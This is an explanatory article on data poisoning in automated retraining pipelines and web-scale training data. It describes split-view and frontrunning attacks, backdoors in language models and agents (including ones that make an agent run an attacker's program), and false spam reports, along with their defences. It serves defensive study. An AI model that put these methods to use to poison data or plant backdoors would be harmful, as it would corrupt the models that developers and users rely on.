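# Data integrity in automated retraining pipelines: where poisoned data enters and how it can be audited

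## How a model is retrained automatically, and what poisoning is

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers collect records of past cases, each labelled with the right answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs closely match those answers. The model becomes less accurate as new cases diverge from those records. For example, spammers change their wording, so a filter trained on last spring's mail makes more mistakes every month. Organisations therefore retrain the model on fresh records, and many use software that does this overnight, unsupervised.

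Automated retraining is part of MLOps, short for machine learning operations. MLOps centers on the training pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that collects and prepares data, then trains, tests and deploys a model. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to DevOps, which joined the teams that write software with the teams that run it. MLOps adds continuous training, which ordinary software does not need.

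Continuous training also gives outsiders a way to influence the model. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Zhang and colleagues place it in the training phase, when it takes effect, but the poisoned records usually get in earlier, at a point where they look like all the others.

### One message through the pipeline

A hypothetical mail provider gathers one million labelled messages a day for its spam filter. Every night, it trains a new filter from scratch on the last seven days of mail. This most recent stretch of training data is called a rolling window, and here it holds seven million messages. Although this provider is invented, Google describes Gmail's filtering as machine learning powered by user feedback.

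On Monday morning, a customer receives a message advertising cheap watches. In the collection step, the mail server saves a copy with the sender's address and the time. The server accepts the message because mail servers are meant to accept mail from strangers.

When the customer presses "report spam", the pipeline treats that click as the correct answer and stores the label "spam" with the message. If the customer had opened the message and replied, the pipeline would have stored the label "legitimate". No employee checks these labels, because a million a day is too many to review.

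The next step is feature extraction. A program computes features from each message, and the model receives these measured properties as input instead of the message itself. Examples are which words occur, how many links there are, and what share of the sender's earlier mail other customers reported. That share depends on months of history, and the program fetches it from a feature store, a shared database that supplies the same features to training and to the deployed model. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers last reviewed in August 2024, recommends such a store because features calculated separately for training and for live use tend to become inconsistent.

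At midnight the pipeline assembles the window of training data and trains the model on it. The watch advertisement is now one of seven million records in the window, and the pipeline will use it in seven nightly runs before dropping it.

The new filter then goes through the release gate, an automatic test that a newly trained model must pass before it replaces the old one. The pipeline scores both filters on recent labelled messages that it kept out of training. Google Cloud's version of the gate also compares results across segments of the data, such as regions, because a model can improve on average but get worse for one group. Google Cloud then recommends a trial on live traffic. If the new filter performs better, the pipeline adds it to the model registry, the store of trained versions from which models are deployed, and the mail servers load it by morning.

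The test messages came in by the same route as the training messages, and the same customers labelled them. If someone has corrupted the labels, the gate may be scoring the new filter against corrupted answers. The filter now in service also creates a feedback loop, because it determines which messages reach customers' inboxes and therefore which ones they have a chance to report.

### What starts a retraining run

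Google Cloud lists five triggers for retraining: a manual start by an engineer, a schedule (as in the spam filter), new data where data arrives irregularly, a measured fall in the model's performance, and a marked shift in the data. Engineers call such a shift drift, a term that also covers changes over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Watching for drift is useful when the correct outputs become known late, because engineers can't yet tell whether accuracy has fallen.

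The same guide says the pipeline should stop and alert a person if a batch has the wrong structure, such as a missing column or impossible values. If the structure is right but the statistics have shifted considerably, the guide treats this as a change in the world and a reason to retrain. That is sensible for legitimate data, but an attacker can imitate such drift by submitting many well-formed malicious records, which can trigger a retraining run that learns from them.

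*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing of retraining as a trade-off between the cost of a new training run and the losses from an ageing model's mistakes. The balance differs a great deal between fields. For a click-prediction system, *X-split Argus* (2026) reports that the model's advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day since its last training data. Its engineers settled on daily updates using the latest three days of data. Shop sales change more slowly, and *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) puts the best retraining interval for ordinary forecasts at three to four weeks on one dataset and eight to ten on another.

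Some teams retrain models in response to alerts instead of on a schedule. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) describes forecasts for 32 boroughs, each with its own model. An alert about unstable accuracy in one borough triggers retraining for that borough only. On most days before August 2020, fewer than ten boroughs had alerts.

### How often it happens in practice

The largest body of evidence comes from Google, where Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) analysed the execution records of 3,000 pipelines for *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*. These pipelines had trained more than 450,000 models over about four months. On average, a pipeline updated its model seven times a day, but 1.12% of pipelines updated theirs more than 100 times a day, and a few trained close to a thousand models a day.

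The fast pipelines raise the mean to seven models a day, but most pipelines trained only one. The mean also counts every model trained, and most were never deployed. Xin and colleagues give the share deployed as one in four in their summary and about one in five in their detailed analysis. A model might not have been deployed because it failed a check, did no better than its predecessor, or was blocked by a limit on how often the deployment system accepted new models. The sample leans towards working systems because it includes only pipelines that deployed at least one model.

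Consecutive training runs in the same pipeline shared about two thirds of their input data on average, partly because of rolling windows and partly because teams trained several model variants on the same data. One bad batch can therefore reach many models. Only about half of the pipelines studied had steps that block deployment when the data has errors or the new model scores badly.

These figures are now more than five years old. Newer reports each describe one company's system, so they cannot replace the averages, but they do show how short the retraining cycle has become. The fastest of these systems is a music recommender at Yandex. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), production receives new weights every ten minutes, and the median time from a listener's action to an updated production model is 45 minutes, which is too short for anyone to review the data.

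Nightly and weekly cycles remain common. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Meta that predicts how fast a computing job will run on different hardware. Meta retrains it every night on about 750,000 job records from the last 30 days, and each completed production run switches live systems to the new version. The pipeline discards a record only if the measured speed is missing or zero. The jobs that the model places then supply the next night's training data. *CI at Scale* (2025) reports that Uber retrains its models for predicting software build times every week on three months of builds. Uber's undated page *From Predictive to Generative* reports more than 20,000 training jobs a month and more than 5,000 models in production across the company. That is roughly four jobs per model per month, including experiments.

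*GenPage* (2026) describes a daily update to Netflix's homepage model that continues from the previous day's weights, whereas the spam filter is trained from scratch each night. The update uses the newest day's data mixed with a sample of older data, and Netflix also retrains the model fully at longer intervals. Starting from the previous weights, called a warm start, saves computing time, but it also carries over whatever the old model learned, good or bad.

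Release gates vary just as much. *Trinity* (2026) describes a recommender that accepts a new version only if it ranks items better than the current one and its predicted click rates stay close to the real ones. In a trial on cryptocurrency forecasts, *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) compared the old and new models' predictions of the same later outcomes before allowing a replacement. Over 48 weeks the gate rejected 414 of 528 proposed changes, and forecasts were better than when models were replaced on a fixed schedule. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a more cautious design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, treats every retrained model as a candidate until a named authority approves it. These gates guard against a model that has become worse at its job, but poisoning does not always make a model worse in a way that such a test can measure.

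### Poisoning by what it does

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim, and the aim largely decides whether anyone notices.

Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy across all inputs until the model is useless. NIST describes an early attack, published by Nelson and colleagues in 2008, that used spam messages padded with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. After training on these messages as spam, the filter treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and blocked legitimate mail. Label flipping is a cruder method in which the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels. NIST notes that it may require poisoning a large share of the training data. Availability attacks usually show up in standard accuracy figures because the damage is large, so a working release gate has a fair chance of stopping them.

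Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen and leaves the rest alone. An attacker might want the spam filter to send one firm's invoices to the junk folder, for example. If the gate tests the new filter on 100,000 messages, one misclassified invoice lowers the measured accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, and only if that invoice is in the sample. A broader version targets a whole subpopulation, such as every message from one region. NIST describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

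A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in image classifiers by adding a small patch to some of the training pictures and changing their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. In the spam filter, the trigger might be an odd phrase in a message's footer, and the filter would let through any message that contained it. The filter would work as well as before on other mail, including the gate's test messages, which would not normally contain the phrase. To use a backdoor, an attacker must also be able to put the trigger into live inputs. This is impossible in some systems, but with a spam filter the attacker only has to send an email.

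Besides these, NIST lists model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's weights directly and may never touch the training data. This can cause any of the misbehaviours above.

Few cases have been confirmed outside the laboratory. NIST cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016. It also cites large campaigns from about the same time, in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. In a third case, someone submitted many near-copies of a ransomware program to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems learned continuously from whatever data they received, and the attackers relied on this.

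### Contributors and writers

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the pipeline. Here, a contributor is someone who can only supply data through the normal channels. A contributor attacking the spam filter can send mail, and may also open accounts and press the "report spam" button. Their data goes through the same checks as everyone else's. They cannot delete other people's messages, and they often cannot control the labels. NIST calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not their labels.

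An attacker with write access can change the pipeline's own stores: the mail archive, the table of labels, the feature store, the training code or the model registry. An attacker may get this access as an employee, with a stolen password, or through a software package that the pipeline installs. They can then alter labels after the checks have run, or edit the test set so that a bad model passes. If they can write to the registry, they don't need poisoned data, because they can replace the finished model.

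The provider can detect a writer's edit by comparing the stored message with a copy made on arrival. This comparison can't detect a contributor's poisoned message, because the message was already poisoned when it arrived and the two copies match.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was public. Data that third parties cannot access may still come from public sources. Among respondents with closed data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, while 10% drew more than three quarters of their data from them. Anyone who can edit the public sources used by that last group can contribute to its training data. These percentages describe access by third parties, so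 they do not measure how many insiders could write to the training data.

Grosse and colleagues also found that much of the research assumes the attacker can alter a large share of the training data. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers they compared, that share was between 10% and 30%. For the spam filter, 10% of a one-week window is 700,000 messages. A contributor would struggle to send that many unnoticed, but a writer could change that many labels with one database command. Some backdoors need far fewer samples.

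The table sets out what each stage of the spam filter's pipeline assumes about its inputs, and which attacker can make the assumption false.

| Stage | Input | Assumption | Who can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining trigger | The clock; in other pipelines, accuracy figures or data statistics | A shift in the data reflects a change in the world | Contributor, where drift starts the run; writer |
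| Collection | Mail from any sender | No single party supplies a large or specially crafted share | Contributor |
| Labelling | Customers' clicks | Each click is the honest opinion of a real customer | Contributor with accounts; writer |
| Feature extraction | Labelled messages and sender histories from the feature store | Stored values are the ones that the extraction code computed from real mail | Writer; contributor, by building up a false sending history |
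| Data validation | The night's batch | Records with the right structure and plausible values are fit to learn from | Contributor; writer, by editing after the check |
| Training | Seven days of features and labels, the training code and, with a warm start, the old weights | The records have not changed since validation, the code is the reviewed version and the old weights are clean | Writer; contributor, through poison that passed the earlier stages |
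| Release gate | The new model and held-back messages | The test labels are right, and harm shows up in the scores | Contributor, with a targeted attack or a backdoor; writer |
| Registry and deployment | A model file marked as approved | The file is the one that passed the gate | Writer |

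## Poisoned data from the web and public datasets

The hypothetical spam filter trains on its customers' mail. Large language and image models need billions of examples, more than most organisations have, so other pipelines train on data from the public web, which anyone can add to.

Much poisoning research assumes that the attacker's data is already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how it could get there. Developers use only part of the web, so someone who posts poisoned pages at random can't be sure that any will end up in a dataset. The paper describes two attacks that remove most of this uncertainty. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the content at a web address after curators have put that address in a dataset. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a page just before a scheduled copy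 is made, and the copy keeps the edit even if moderators soon undo it.

### Split-view poisoning

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, without the images themselves. LAION-400M, released in 2021 for training models that connect pictures with text, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption for the picture at that address. Maintainers publish lists because storing the pictures would be expensive and distributing them would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants the pictures downloads them from the original sites, perhaps years later.

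By the time someone downloads the pictures, some of the sites have changed hands. A domain name's owner must keep renewing it, and once the owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name. The buyer controls every address under it and can send a different picture to each future downloader, but can't alter the captions, which are part of the published list, or add new addresses to the list.

To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and then checked whether a registrar offered it for sale. The table gives some of their results. PubFig and VGG Face are collections of celebrity faces, and the other datasets pair images with captions.

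| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images that $1,000 of domains would control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker on a smaller budget would start with the domains that cost the least per image. For LAION-400M, $60 a year buys control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. New datasets are vulnerable too. When Carlini and colleagues tested COYO-700M on the day of its release, some of its domains had already lapsed because the dataset had taken nearly a year to collect.

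The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They excluded ordinary web crawlers by counting only visitors that requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but their server returned only error messages. A retraining pipeline that downloads the pictures again for each run is exposed every time, so keeping the first copy limits the risk to one download.

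They also tested whether swapping pictures under fixed captions would affect a model. For each of ten target labels, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 LAION-400M images that were on purchasable domains and had the word in their captions. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with one unrelated picture. They then trained an image-and-text model on the result, and it assigned the unrelated picture to the target label in 60% of cases. In a second test, they put harmless pictures under captions that the dataset marks as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on this type of model, flagged 90% of those pictures as unsafe.

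Each percentage comes from ten targets in a single training run, so neither is precise. But the experiment does answer the objection that the attacker cannot control the captions. Among the 400 million captions on the list, enough suitable ones are on domains that anyone can buy.

### Hashes and what they cost

The obvious defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The maintainer computes a hash of each picture when collecting it and publishes the hash beside the picture's address. The downloader hashes each picture again and discards any that doesn't match. This prevents split-view poisoning if the published hashes are safe from tampering.

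Checking downloaded images against their original hashes discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode images, and each of these changes the hash. A strict check would therefore have rejected 62% of the available images and left a third of the original dataset. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small visual changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original.

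Before the study, only PubFig and one other of the ten datasets had hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two didn't check them. The researchers warned the maintainers, who then added hashes to six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released after the study's first version, still had no hashes when the final version appeared in 2024.

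Hashes that a maintainer adds years later have another weakness, because they are computed from whatever is online at that point. Nobody saved LAION-400M's original image files, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. If a domain had changed owners before that download, an image substituted by the new owner would pass the check.

The reviewers who accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. Their Conceptual Captions figures suggest that many dataset users know how to check hashes but choose not to because checking would leave them with a third as many pictures.

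### Frontrunning a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape its live site. Instead, it publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and developers train language models on those. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, so an attacker who edits at a random time will probably fail. However, a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied.

That moment was easy to predict. When Carlini and colleagues did their study, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the whole job took nearly a day. The pace hardly varied from one snapshot to the next, which gives a simple rule:

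expected copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (article's copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

For example, if the last snapshot reached an article nine hours after it began, and the next one begins at midnight, it should reach the same article at about 9 a.m. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the start times but not when each article was copied. The edit history narrows this down, because the copying must have happened between the last edit in the snapshot and the first one missing from it. Neighbouring articles narrow it further, since the program copies them in order.

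The predicted copying times were usually accurate to within 30 minutes, and the true copying time was uncertain by about another 27 minutes. An attacker could therefore place an edit within roughly an hour of the copy. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of the edits that volunteers reverted had lasted longer than that.

Carlini and colleagues combined these figures article by article and estimated that an attacker could get poisoned text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They allowed one attempt per article and counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest possible copying time and was still in place at the latest possible one. Both choices lower the estimate, but ignoring bans and limits on editing speed raises it, as does picking the best lead time with hindsight. The researchers made no edits themselves because this would have harmed the encyclopedia.

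English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so poisoning 6.5% of them would take about 400,000 bad edits in a day. Wikipedia would certainly notice, and the researchers say that poisoning on this scale is unlikely. The figure is more useful as an estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit gets through, which is what matters to an attacker who needs to poison a few hundred articles.

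Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Of the 35 other language editions in the study, 22 had higher estimates than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Their snapshots finish sooner and vary less, so the timing is easier to predict. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

### Random order and delayed release

One remedy is to copy the articles in random order over a full day. An attacker would then have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure it was copied. Vandalism lasted 2.5 hours on average, so Carlini and colleagues estimate that random order would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). An attacker with many accounts could weaken this defense by restoring the edit each time someone removed it.

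The 10% left unprotected is higher than the 6.5% that the attack was estimated to achieve without any defence. The first figure comes from an average, while the second is a cautious estimate that counts every doubtful case as a failed attack. The difference between them therefore doesn't show how much safer random order would make the snapshots.

The second remedy is to delay the release. Wikipedia would copy each article, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. Half of the reverted edits in the study disappeared within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. A day's delay matters little for a snapshot that appears twice a month. The corrections must come from trusted accounts because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

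Neither remedy helps if the edit looks correct to a human reader or if the article is so obscure that nobody checks it for weeks. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot schedule.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as poisoning a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage means the attacker has to poison more text as models grow. A model with 13 billion weights trains on roughly 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens. On this view, training on more data protects large models.

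In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly the same as models and their training sets grow. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

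Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The attack aimed to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

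The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% (about one token in 600,000) for the largest. Random inspection is unlikely to find documents that rare.

The result was similar for a second behaviour. The researchers continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on text that taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had about the same success rate, whatever the share.

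It also held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and p the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

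As p grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. By the formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so the exact numbers mean little, but the raw results also show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on n. When they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000.

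The number of poisoned examples required depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. On GPT-3.5-turbo, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the highest learning rate tested, and 90 were needed at the lowest.

### Harder behaviours need more

Gibberish is a convenient test because researchers can measure it during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from web text. They can't yet measure a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, because a model that hasn't learned to refuse will comply anyway. But gibberish is also easy to learn, since almost any nonsense counts as success. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned documents.

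*SilentCall* (2026) covers backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls (requests to run other software). In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with four billion weights, no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. This supports the view that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in earlier fine-tuning tests.

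In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean training to produce agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's address. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in normal work without any action by the attacker.

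With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent, with four billion weights, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests with file paths. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols in an unrelated task, the 32-attempt rate was 10.5%. Some of the gap may be because the requests with file paths were about setting up machines, where running a downloaded script is plausible, while the rare-string test excluded such requests.

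In that experiment, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish, the attack had a success rate of zero in all five combinations of model size and trigger they tried. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of requests.

These smaller tests don't show whether the required number of documents stays constant for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. That pattern fits neither a fixed number nor a fixed share. Each figure comes from one training run, and at the 0.1% level three runs of the same design ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so chance could account for much of the pattern. The study does show that defenders shouldn't treat 250 documents as a universal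 threshold.

### Comments on other people's pages

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public copy of a large part of the web. Common Crawl provides 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while Wikipedia provides 0.067%. Hashes, random order and delayed release are of little use against poisoning in Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare with and no moderator for the web as a whole.

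Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on somebody else's web page would reach such a corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled pages from a late-2025 crawl had a recognisable comment system.
- 71.9% of comments survived when software extracted the plain text from a page.
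- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality.

The product is 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages, which an automated commenting program could do. At the 6.5% success rate estimated for Wikipedia, the same number would take about 3,800 well-timed edits.

The first probability is likely too high because it doesn't account for spam filters and other defences against bots. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites. They inserted poisoned text into saved pages and tested automatic posting on their own test sites. They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes, but to reach that total an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows comments.

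The content of a poisoned document also affects its chance of reaching the training data intact. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted claims, such as one car brand being better than another. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment went directly into the training data, so that number doesn't include any poisoned documents an attacker would lose before training.

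Attackers can't use advertisements to poison Common Crawl because advertising networks load them with scripts after the page opens, and Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts. Comments get through because the usual filters evaluate an article and the comments below it together. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before filtering, or comparing successive crawls and flagging pages with new comments.

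### Fading under clean training

A backdoor may weaken if the model continues training on clean data. After planting the German backdoor in Pythia, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they could not explain the pattern from only three mixtures. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero.

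Corrective examples worked much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a similar treatment almost eliminated the one in Pythia. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, so a defender can't write them without knowing what the backdoor does.

The 2026 studies differ on how poisoning affects larger models. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for the command-running backdoor, which had higher success rates in larger models. The success rate for the file-path trigger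 was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor persisted because their most effective documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, and later training taught the agent to use tools without contradicting that fact. In models of the same size trained on imitation chat transcripts instead, the final success rate was only 3.2%. If this explanation is right, clean data removes a backdoor mainly when it covers the same situation, and a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data would be hard to remove. Nobody has tested this on models as large as current commercial ones.

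### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one domain whose images had visibly changed after a sale. The new owner, a speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement.

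LAION-400M was harder to check. By August 2022, 183 million of its images, spread over 4.2 million domains, had changed. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. The sample could easily have missed a small attack on a few cheap domains. The search also covered only two datasets and one of the two attacks.

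In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners released *AI Data Security*, guidance on risks to data throughout the life of an AI system. CPO Magazine reported that the guidance describes split-view and frontrunning poisoning, and the magazine presented both as methods that attackers have been seen using. Carlini and colleagues' measurements do not support that claim, since they found no case of split-view poisoning and did not search for frontrunning poisoning. The confirmed cases of Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal involved data that users sent directly to the system, not public datasets.

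A false answer from a chatbot is poor evidence of whether its training data was poisoned. Many chatbots search the web while composing a reply, so they can repeat a planted claim that was never in their training data. To attribute the answer to poisoning, an investigator would have to turn off the search, find the claim in the training data and show that a model trained without it answers differently.

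A backdoor may leave even less evidence to investigate. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained never produced the malicious command on a standard set of 300 clean test tasks, and scored as well as clean models on general benchmarks. The lack of known attacks on web datasets is therefore stronger evidence against attacks that cause visible damage than against backdoors that activate only on a trigger.

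## Poisoned data from users, devices and labellers

A deployed system that records and trains on its users' actions is easier to poison than a web dataset. An attacker can poison it through normal use, whereas poisoning a web dataset requires getting a page or picture into somebody else's collection.

### Spam that makes a filter block good mail

The 2008 attack with padded spam targeted SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested what an outsider could do to an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes on all its incoming mail. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and that every attack message would enter the training data labelled "spam". Because that label is correct, more careful labelling would not prevent the attack.

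SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving out a small adjustment for rare words, the score is:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and "scaffolding" appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. If an attacker then sends 101 spam messages containing the word, s rises to about 2% while h stays at 0.4%, and the score rises to 0.83. The filter classifies a message by combining the scores of its most indicative words. Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score without changing the others, so the best attack message contains every word that the victim's legitimate mail might contain.

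Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. They then tried the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, which added slang and misspellings. When attack messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. But the attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained about six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

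A focused attack is less conspicuous. A company bidding for a contract might want the customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid, so it sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. In a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack messages changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target emails tested, even though the attacker guessed only 30% of each target's words.

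The researchers also tried two defences. The first discarded messages that reduced accuracy in a small trial. It caught every dictionary-attack message but could not tell focused attacks from ordinary spam, because a focused attack harms only a message that has not arrived yet. The second recalculated the cut-off scores for "spam" and "legitimate" at each retraining. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but with just 1% of the training data poisoned, it moved almost all the spam into SpamBayes's "unsure" category, which users would have had to sort by hand.

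### False "not spam" reports

Most spammers want the opposite error, where the filter lets spam through, so they need users to mark their mail as legitimate. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft was suing a Connecticut spammer over messages to its Hotmail service. An associate had argued that the messages weren't spam, because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. The spammer was believed to have created those accounts in order to reclassify the messages.

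Other spammers hijack real accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider, where bots used hijacked accounts to mark incoming spam as "not spam". The false votes let the spammers' servers keep sending for longer. The paper's detection method, which groups accounts by behaviour, flagged 1.1 million accounts as probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

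Gmail has faced the same tactic. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein does not give message counts or say whether any attempt succeeded, although NIST describes campaigns of millions of emails against Gmail.

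### Limits per account and reputation

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user or internet address can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. In the hypothetical spam filter, an attacker who wants to control 1% of a day's labels needs 10,000 false reports. One account could send them all if there were no limit, but the attacker would need 2,000 accounts if each were limited to five reports a day.

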